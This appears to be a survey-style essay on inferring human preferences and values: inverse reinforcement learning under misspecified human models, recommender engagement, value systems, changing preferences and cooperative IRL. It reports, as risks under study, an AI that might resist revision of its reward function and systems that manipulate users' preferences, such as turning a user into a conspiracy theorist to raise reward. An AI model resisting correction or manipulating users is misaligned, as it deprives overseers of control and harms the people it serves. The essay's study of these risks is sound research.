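This kind of correction works only if people agree on the rule. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed \$1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. No one who maximises expected utility would make both choices, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from each option. Some people regard making both choices as a mistake, and others as a sensible way to value certainty.

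Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their answers after hearing an argument for the other side. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. An observer that learned from all these people would have several incompatible ways to separate wants from mistakes. If it used only the views of the person it was observing, the result could depend on when and how it asked.

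*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether people always have definite preferences to infer. It argues that people construct some of their preferences instead of having them ready, and that some of their values can't be ranked against each other. Christiano similarly suspects that the question itself is badly defined. If the paper is right, the disagreements aren't always due to someone being wrong.

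Gorman and Armstrong propose further assumptions for such conflicts, such as that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes, or that an AI should disregard the person's unconscious prejudices. They think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, partly because people use many of these assumptions without being aware of them. They expect developers to try some assumptions, watch what the AI does with them and revise them. Until the developers finish, the AI will be pursuing a partly wrong reward function, and a capable AI might try to prevent the next revision.

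## How errors in the model of a person distort the inferred reward

Better psychology and more data can reduce *misspecification*, the mismatch between a behavioural model and the person's actual planner, but they can't remove it. It therefore matters whether an observer with a nearly correct model also infers a nearly correct reward function. If it does, every improvement to the model brings the observer closer to knowing what the person wants. Skalse and Abate warn that misspecification may be "practically insurmountable" if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

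### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe several things an observer can get wrong about a person. The observer may think she had an option that she didn't have, and conclude that she strongly preferred not to take it. It may be wrong about what she knows. If she walks to a closed café, an observer that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she just wanted a walk. It may also miss her long-term plans, because most records are too short or too patchy to contain them. A website might record that a student reads course notes most days, but not that she passes the exam and gets an internship.

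Their main example is a woman who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer has to infer how much she values the finished paper. Since handing it in early is slightly better, a fully rational person would either write it on the first day or never write it. One observer assumed she was rational apart from some random error, and after six days it was almost certain that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally wrote it, the observer's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all nine days to random error. A second observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. The first observer was most wrong shortly before the deadline, when she might have needed help most.

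### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies observers that are wrong about a person's options. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An observer that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

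Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends on the whole *choice set*, meaning everything the person could have picked. Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses, that the flashy packet is worth 2 to her and the cheap one nothing, or the reverse. With β at 1 and both packets in the choice set, she buys the flashy one with probability 0.881 under the first hypothesis and 0.119 under the second. If the observer starts at even odds, one purchase of the flashy packet raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the observer knew that she had seen only the flashy packet, both hypotheses would give her purchase a probability of 1, and it would learn nothing. An observer that wrongly assumes she saw both packets therefore becomes more confident with each purchase, even though the purchases contain no information about which packet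 she prefers.

Freedman and colleagues also simulated people crossing a grid with patches of lava, each choosing the best path from a limited set. The observer assumed a different set. They measured the loss as how much worse a machine did with this observer's conclusions than with those of an observer that knew the real set. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tested, and some types helped as often as they hurt. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the person had overlooked the best path and the observer had overlooked some of the paths she did consider. That was about nine times the average for the next-worst type, and the largest loss was 24.7. In this situation, the person may have picked the better of two bad paths, while the observer compares her path only with good ones. Her path is then the worst on the observer's list, so the observer concludes that she likes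 lava and long paths.

Because of this result, Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer should err on the side of assuming too many options. That advice would not have helped in the peanuts example, where the observer wrongly included a packet the shopper never saw.

### Concepts the person does not use

Someone can also see an option without recognising it as one. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because she doesn't know what the markings mean. An observer that assumes she knows what a bike lane is might think she wants a bicycle to hit her.

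They tested this in three mazes. A walker prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but in two of the mazes the only way to the bakery is through unlocked buildings, and she believes she can't walk through any building. She therefore goes to the bakery once and the fast-food restaurant twice. A standard IRL observer, which modelled her as planning with the true map, inferred with high confidence that she preferred fast food. An observer that inferred her reward function together with her understanding of the map correctly found that she preferred the bakery.

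Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70% got this case right, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. The instructions had told them that some walkers overlook the openings, so they, like the second observer, had only this one misunderstanding to consider. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a person might misunderstand countless features of a real street, and that a hand-written list of them would not be enough.

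### How to measure the error in a reward

These examples involve fairly large mistakes about the person. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the effect of small ones in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In their otherwise ideal setting, the observer knows the person's policy exactly and finds a reward function that explains it perfectly under the observer's own, slightly wrong, behavioural model.

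Measuring how wrong that reward function is requires a distance between reward functions. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by the same positive constant changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. Also, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close as numbers but lead to opposite behaviour.

Their distance therefore compares how two reward functions rank policies. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version, which removes differences that don't affect the ranking. The standard version is found by taking all the reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping or by redistribution over next states, choosing the one with the smallest numbers, and scaling it to a fixed length. The distance is half the gap between the two standard versions. It is 0 if both reward functions rank all policies the same way and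 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite ways. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies is at a distance of 0.5 from any that isn't. If the distance is small, a machine that pursues one reward function can't do very badly by the other.

### Small errors with large effects

The first result concerns small errors in the policy itself, which could come from a slight unmodelled bias or too few observations. Skalse and Abate proved that, however small the error, no *continuous* behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true reward functions. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward function causes only a small change in the policy, as is the case for Boltzmann rationality.

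For example, suppose β is 1 and the boy with the two sweets prefers blue by 0.01 after allowing for the walk. He chooses blue 50.25% of the time. If he preferred red by 0.01, he would choose blue 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse these opposite preferences. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out over a trip and leave only a tiny preference.

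This example isn't very worrying, since a boy who barely prefers blue loses little if a machine brings him red. The distance doesn't measure how strong his preference is.

The results on discounting and on the environment are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, however slight the error, the reward function it infers can be about 0.5 or more from the true one, a distance at which they describe rewards as nearly unrelated. The same is true if it assumes the wrong transition probabilities. Both results cover optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy agents, and the result on discounting needs only an environment in which actions make some difference. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary considerably, so an observer is unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right.

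One of their examples is a slippery grid. When an agent tries to go right, it is equally likely to move right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right. The other directions work the same way, and an agent that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side. Here are two reward functions for this grid, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
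| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

An attempt to go right is worth 1 on average under A. Under B it is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, which is also 1. An attempt to go left is worth −1 under both, and going up or down is worth 0. A woman with either reward function would therefore behave the same way on this grid and usually try to go right.

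Now suppose the observer thinks the floor isn't slippery. It sees her head right and infers reward function A, under which she likes moving right. But if her real reward function is B, she heads right only because she hopes to slip. On a dry floor, a machine acting on A would take her right, the direction she would like least.

An observer would almost certainly notice this much slipping. But suppose it believes that she goes straight 34.3% of the time, when the true figure is 33.3%. If straight right is worth −132.3 to her and diagonally right is worth 67.7, with the signs reversed for left, then trying to go right is still worth about 1 on the real floor, but about −1 under the observer's probabilities. An even smaller error can flip the sign in the same way if the rewards are larger.

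An error in β is harmless by comparison if the observer can rescale all the rewards together, because it then changes only their scale. Suppose instead that the observer fixes the cost of each step at 1, and that red is really worth 6 to the boy and blue 10. If β is really 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, it has to infer that blue is worth 9 to explain his choices, so it underestimates how far he would walk for blue.

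### What the worst case leaves out

These theorems describe a worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the observer would do well with nearly all others. That pair may also be unrealistic, since few people love slipping diagonally but hate walking straight. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid some of these results, as it may for transfer to a new environment, provided the set still contains the person's true reward function.

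Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already found that how much an error in the human model distorts the inferred reward depends on what one assumes. They too proved a pessimistic result. When actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, a tiny bias can lead to a very large error if it affects exactly the actions that the observer recorded. They considered this unlikely in practice and looked for conditions that rule it out.

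Their main condition is *log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that as the reward for one option rises, an action that has become less likely doesn't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

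Here $\theta^*$ denotes the parameters of the true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the observer's estimate of them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's policy $\pi^*$ is from the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the behavioural model gives for the same reward function, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant $c$ is larger when her actions depend more sharply on the reward. As the model improves, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

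They also derived limits on the divergence that errors in the discount factor and the dynamics can cause. These limits shrink smoothly to zero as the errors do, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.89 mistaken for 0.9, the limit is 7.3, while the divergence for a model that gave every action equal probability could never exceed 1.4.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players and gradually mixed it into the observer's model, which initially assumed near-perfect play. As they mixed in more of the policy, the error in the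 inferred position fell steadily, with no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large one in the reward.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they measure error by directly comparing the numbers in the reward functions. The first objection explains most of the disagreement. The theorems on discounting and dynamics depend on many reward functions fitting the same behaviour, an ambiguity that Hong and colleagues set aside. In their experiments, the observer had to infer only a single number, so large rewards that cancel out could not arise. Small errors in the model are therefore probably tolerable when designers already know almost everything about the reward, but the worst case matters more when they know less.

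### When biases help the observer

Chan and colleagues found that some biases make a person's behaviour more informative about her preferences than perfectly rational behaviour would be, provided the observer models the biases correctly. They simulated a driver who has to merge into traffic and may care more or less about speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the same two cars whatever she prefers, so her driving reveals almost nothing about her preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if she cares a lot about speed, and merges normally if she cares less.

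The observer had to choose between four possible reward functions and knew how far ahead the driver planned. For the driver who looked furthest ahead, the observer's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 25%, which is no better than guessing. For the most short-sighted driver, the equivalent probability was 50%. In small random environments, every type of bias tested except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which it was more informative than perfect rationality.

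The benefit disappears if the observer gets the bias wrong. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For instance, a short-sighted agent may choose a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A Boltzmann observer infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

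But the observer didn't need an exact model. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, even if the observer was wrong about the bias's strength. It could also mistake one form of short-sightedness for another and still do better. All these agents were simulated, each with a single bias, whereas real people combine many. Even so, the results suggest that researchers gain more by identifying people's main biases than by measuring any one of them precisely.

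### Newer methods

Recent work tries either to make fewer assumptions about people or to limit the damage when the assumptions are wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses no explicit behavioural model. It trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is known. The method scored close to the maximum on the mazes with biased demonstrators that Shah and colleagues had used. It can also learn from gestures, which indicate a goal without achieving it. But it requires such examples, and it works only if people behave the same way during use as in training, so a network trained on patient people could misread an impatient one.

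*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, since people improve at a task with practice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer a person's biases from their behaviour, and draws on the same research into simplified mental maps that Rane and colleagues used.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) deals with errors in the model of the environment. The method considers every set of transition probabilities within a certain distance of a given set, and picks the task description that gives the best imitation of the expert in the worst case. This protects imitation of a skill against such errors, but doesn't ensure that the machine has found what the expert wants.

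*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to answering Skalse and Abate. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. If the expert doesn't behave quite as the model assumes, the guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The limit on the weights probably helps, because it excludes the very large rewards that the worst cases require. The guarantees no longer hold if the person cares about something that isn't among the known features.

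### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Developers judge learned observers such as ToMnet largely by how well they predict behaviour. In Skalse and Abate's theorems, the observer's reward function perfectly reproduces the person's policy in the environment where the observer learned, so testing its predictions of her behaviour there could not reveal that the reward is wrong.

The bound from Hong and colleagues links the error in the inferred reward to a measure of what the behavioural model would predict if it had the person's true reward function. Developers don't know that function, so they can only measure how well the model predicts with the reward it inferred. That score can be excellent even when both the model and the reward are wrong, because the error in the reward can make up for the error in the model.

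Steinhardt and Evans describe how this could happen over a long period. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but small errors about how she pursues it could be wrong on two days, and so score lower. Training for accuracy would then favour the model with the wrong goal.

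They consider the objection that a system with the right goal would eventually outperform one with the wrong goal, because it would also predict finer details, such as how she goes about the task. They reply that researchers have expected this before and been wrong. For a long time, language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built around it.

They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that depend most on the reward. In this example, developers could test what each system predicts she will do if someone cancels the goal on day 50. The first would predict that she carries on with the task, and the second that she stops.

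## From inferred preferences to human values

A machine may have the right model of a person and correctly infer what she will choose and how strongly each option attracts her. It can still serve her badly by acting on this inference, because people often choose things they would rather do without. A guest at a party may eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will take the bowl away. If the host correctly predicts that she will keep eating and refills it, her evening gets worse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain why many people regret the time they spend on online platforms.

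### What clicks leave out

A recommender system that learns from clicks and viewing time is in the host's position. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise her thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Her thoughtful side enjoys the items until it has had enough, and after that each further item only takes up time she could have spent elsewhere.

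Let $v$ be the average value of an item while she still enjoys them, and $W$ the value of spending the same time on something else. After each item, she still wants more with probability $q$. An item appeals to her impulsive side with probability $p$, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". If a visit is worth making at all, her expected net benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

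$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here are three cases with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Either change doubles the length of a visit, so the platform can't tell from viewing time whether it has doubled the user's benefit or eliminated it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only the moreishness of its content, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform increases moreishness any further, she stops visiting, so engagement would rise steadily and then drop to zero. Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, in which case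 some extra moreishness helps her before more of it harms her.

The model doesn't show how often real platforms are in this position. It also counts the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption, though most people who have deleted an app to stop themselves using it would probably accept it. In the model, the user's thoughtful side decides whether to open the site, so a platform can learn more about what she wants from whether she comes back than from how long she stays.

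### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much such errors matter depends on what the machine is for. Rohin Shah distinguishes two aims. In *ambitious value learning*, which he defines in *What is ambitious value learning?*, an AI learns from human behaviour a utility function that captures what people care about. Such a function can score a whole course of events, not just single steps. It must be good enough that a system far more capable than people could make the world better for them than they could themselves by maximising it. *Narrow value learning*, the subject of *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), aims only for behaviour that people want in some limited domain.

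Ambitious value learning leaves little room for error, because a powerful system will pursue whatever the learned utility function scores highly, even where the function is wrong. The function must also cover situations so new that people haven't yet worked out how they would judge them. To set practical obstacles aside, Shah assumed that the learner had unlimited computing power and could place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories to match. A reader objected that someone with different memories may become a different person with different values, so the experiments might not reveal a single utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to doubt every plan in which an AI maximises a human utility function.

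A narrow learner may imitate someone, but it can also do better than its teacher, because people can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. Its domain can be as small as someone's taste in food or as large as her goals in life, and narrow value learning in the widest domain amounts to ambitious value learning. Shah classes nearly all research on preference learning as narrow, including most work on IRL.

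Goal inference plausibly serves the narrow aim. The methods that work best choose among a few goals, or weigh a few features, in an environment that researchers have described in advance. A robot that sees a man reach for a cup can move it closer without knowing whether he values the tea or the break from work, and he can push the cup away if the robot has guessed wrong. The ambitious aim would require the robot to know how much he values the tea and the break compared with everything else in his life. The boundary between the two aims can shift. A recommender system that chooses the next video has a narrow task, but one that chooses much of what someone watches for years affects far more of her life than a single evening.

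### Inferring values from other values

An ambitious learner would need to infer what people value in situations where nobody has ever watched them choose. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will like a band she has never heard. They are less useful for highly personal situations, and they fail for events without precedent, such as a new kind of catastrophe. The problem also grows as machines become more capable, because they can affect more outcomes.

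His proposed solution is that people value most things because of what they lead to. An observer who knows someone's basic values and her beliefs about causes and effects can therefore work out many of her other values, in the same way that inverse planning connects goals with actions. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and the $x_i$ are outcomes that it affects. The impact on an outcome $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to its expected value:

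$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = {} & \big[V(x)P(x\mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big] \\ & - \big[V(x)P(x\mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her, and that she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −8 − (−20), or 12. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. He argues that a standard IRL system might miss this and conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A machine with that reward function would send her for another injection even if she were immune.

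The inference also works backwards. If Miriam has the injection despite 5 points of time and discomfort, the flu must be at least 42 points worse for her than staying well, since 5 divided by 0.12 is about 42. An observer can then predict a choice they have never seen her make. If she believes that a mask would lower her risk by another 6 percentage points, wearing one is worth at least 2.5 points to her, so she should wear it if the nuisance amounts to 2 points.

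This prediction fails if the observer is wrong about her reasons. Perhaps her employer required the vaccination and she hardly minds the flu. Or perhaps she believed the vaccine would lower her risk by 50 points, in which case the flu need only be 10 points worse than staying well, and the mask may be worth as little as 0.6. The observer sees the same injection in every case, so inferring one value from another is subject to the same ambiguity as inferring values from behaviour, and any error carries over to the derived values. The observer must also avoid counting a benefit twice. If Miriam dreads the flu partly because she would miss a wedding, the value of staying well already includes attending the wedding.

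A further limit is that the chain of reasons has to end in something Miriam values for its own sake, and the formula takes $r(o)$ as given. De Font-Reaulx's scorpion is an easy case, since being stung is bad for nearly everything a person cares about. The same is true of large catastrophes, which worry him most, and here his argument is convincing. But suppose a company offers Miriam a talking likeness of her late mother. It might comfort her, prolong her grief and offend her sense of what she owes the dead. An observer that knew all these effects would still need to know how much each one matters to her, which she may not know herself.

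De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when someone values smoking only because he falsely believes it is harmless. Even if the machine inferred both the value and the mistaken belief, it would still have to decide whether to bring him cigarettes.

### Preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should not take people's preferences as their target. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason, which determines what the person would want next. Two people may prefer the same film to another, one because it is beautiful and the other because it is short, but they will disagree about a beautiful film that lasts four hours. The paper therefore proposes modelling decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by several standards, such as beauty or honesty, weigh the results against each other where they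 can, and then choose.

Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. The paper's example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income abroad would make her prefer to move, but many people would still have no preference. A utility function assigns each option a single number, so one option must rank higher or the two must tie.

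The usual reward functions also score one step at a time, so they can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the present situation includes what the person promised.

The paper also objects that some preferences are a poor guide to what is good. People adapt their wishes to what is available, so someone who has lived under oppression may no longer want freedoms that she would value if she had them. Some people also want to hurt others. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, describes how an agent can satisfy its preferences consistently, but it doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

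The paper proposes instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, put her considered values ahead of a passing request, and refuse to harm others on her behalf.

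Defenders of preferences have good replies. For everyday tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people do trade quality against cost and time against comfort, and the paper accepts that a learned reward function can work well there. For larger questions, a defender can say that the target was always a person's *informed preferences*, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer, rather than whatever she happens to choose. These would exclude the smoker's mistake, and probably the crisps. Relying on preferences also protects people from paternalistic machines. Someone has to write the standards for a good assistant, and if the people affected must agree to them, the standards will depend on those people's preferences. The assistant would still have to learn what each user wants in order to help her.

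Preferences are therefore necessary evidence, whichever side is right about the target. But appealing to informed preferences makes the observer's task harder. The observer can't see how a person would choose with better information and more reflection, and must infer this from her actual behaviour. If she would still find the two countries impossible to rank, even a perfect inference would not produce a ranking.

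### Learning how much each value counts

Some researchers keep several values separate and try to learn how much weight each person gives them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these weights, together with the preferences that follow from them, a person's *value system*. In one of their examples, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly longer one on a motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is less efficient and efficiency matters more to her.

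The method first learns what each value means in the domain from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then uses maximum-entropy IRL to find the value weights that best explain an agent's behaviour.

The method assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values, that everyone in the society means roughly the same thing by them, and that experts can supply the comparisons. It also assumes that each agent chooses by its values alone, except to break ties, and combines them as a weighted sum with no negative weights. These assumptions exclude many of the difficulties that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes, such as values that a person can't weigh against each other.

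The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters balance professionalism against proximity, which here means doing everything possible to save lives. Evacuating people from a fierce fire serves proximity, but may be unprofessional because it endangers the firefighter. In the second, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

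In the road simulation, the method learned the meanings almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons for each value. It learned them less exactly in the firefighter simulation, even with 10,000 comparisons, because how well an action serves a value there depends on the circumstances in more complicated ways. It still recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002, and the resulting value systems ranked more than 99% of pairs of action sequences correctly. For the drivers, the figure was at least 95%, but some of the weights were wrong:

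| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the method learned | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

This driver doesn't care about sustainability, but roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes and the error is harmless on these roads. If electric cars ended this correlation, a machine with the learned weights would accept one extra unit of travel time to save four units of fuel, which the driver would never do.

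The results for the weights are also a best case, because the researchers gave the method each simulated agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. They acknowledge they haven't yet tested it on real sequences of decisions. In the road simulation, "sustainability" just means low fuel consumption, so the method learned how to weigh measures that people had already chosen to represent values.

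### When people want different things

Even perfect knowledge of each person's values would leave a machine that serves several people with a problem. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 offers a way to combine their preferences. If everyone has a utility function and shares the same beliefs, the machine satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, and it prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

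$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people she would be should consider each equally likely.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a flat. A warm room is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and a cool room is worth 6 to Ben and nothing to Ann. A machine that gives their utilities equal weight turns up the heating. But an observer could double all of Ben's numbers, halve his β if his choices are noisy, and explain his behaviour equally well. The cool room is then worth 12, and the machine turns the heating down. Watching Ann and Ben separately for longer can't settle this, because their choices don't put their utilities on a common scale. Someone has to decide how to compare their utilities, or the two have to agree on a rule, such as taking turns. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours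 agreement, partly because people with different interests are more likely to accept it.

### When the machine changes what people want

People's preferences also change over time. Some changes come from learning, and a machine that aims for informed preferences can allow for them. Others don't make a person better informed, as when her tastes drift or she takes up a new way of life. In those cases, neither her earlier nor her later preferences are a correction of the other set.

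Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order her fast food. The assistant understands both requests but must decide which one to obey. It may also have influenced her change of mind. An assistant that learned to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat well.

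To study such cases, the researchers let the person's reward function $R_\theta$ depend on her state of mind $\theta$, which the machine's actions can change. Two obvious objectives for the machine are

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The real-time objective scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment, while the initial objective scores every moment by what she wanted at the start.

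In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores such content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores more of it at 100. Under the real-time objective, showing it three times brings −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over any period longer than two steps the system does best by converting him, even if nobody intends the manipulation. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement come closest to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

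The initial objective protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". It would also affect a therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences while the client still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking.

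Most people would say that Bob's original preferences should count. The mathematics alone doesn't support this answer, because the same numbers can also describe a system that introduces a man to exercise, which he hates on the first day and loves from then on. In that case, many people would side with the later preferences. Even an observer that knew every reward function a person could come to have, and exactly how the system's actions would lead to each, would not know which to serve.

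Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Each either rewarded influence that people would object to, or was so restrictive that in many situations the machine could only do nothing. They suspect that no definition of the best behaviour will work in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic that machines can find acceptable compromises, because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

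## How an inferred preference becomes a machine's objective

A machine that watches a man every morning can infer that he wants coffee, but it might do nothing with that information. If its designers copied his reward function into it, it might even compete with him for coffee.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the coffee example to argue for a third design. The robot's one fixed objective is to maximise the man's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Watching him changes its estimate of his reward but not its objective.

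### A game with one shared reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, treats the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*. At each step $t$, both players see the state $s_t$, choose their actions $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$, and see what the other did. They are trying to maximise the same total:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right].$$

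The parameter θ represents what the human wants, and only the human knows it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it during the game. The robot therefore has reason to consider both what an action achieves and what it might reveal about θ.

In classical IRL, the observer watches passively and assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. In the game, the man can show the robot where he keeps the spare coffee, and the robot can ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Nobody has to program teaching or asking as separate goals, because both players gain when the robot learns what the man wants.

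Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not everything that has happened. The game was still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

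### When it pays to teach

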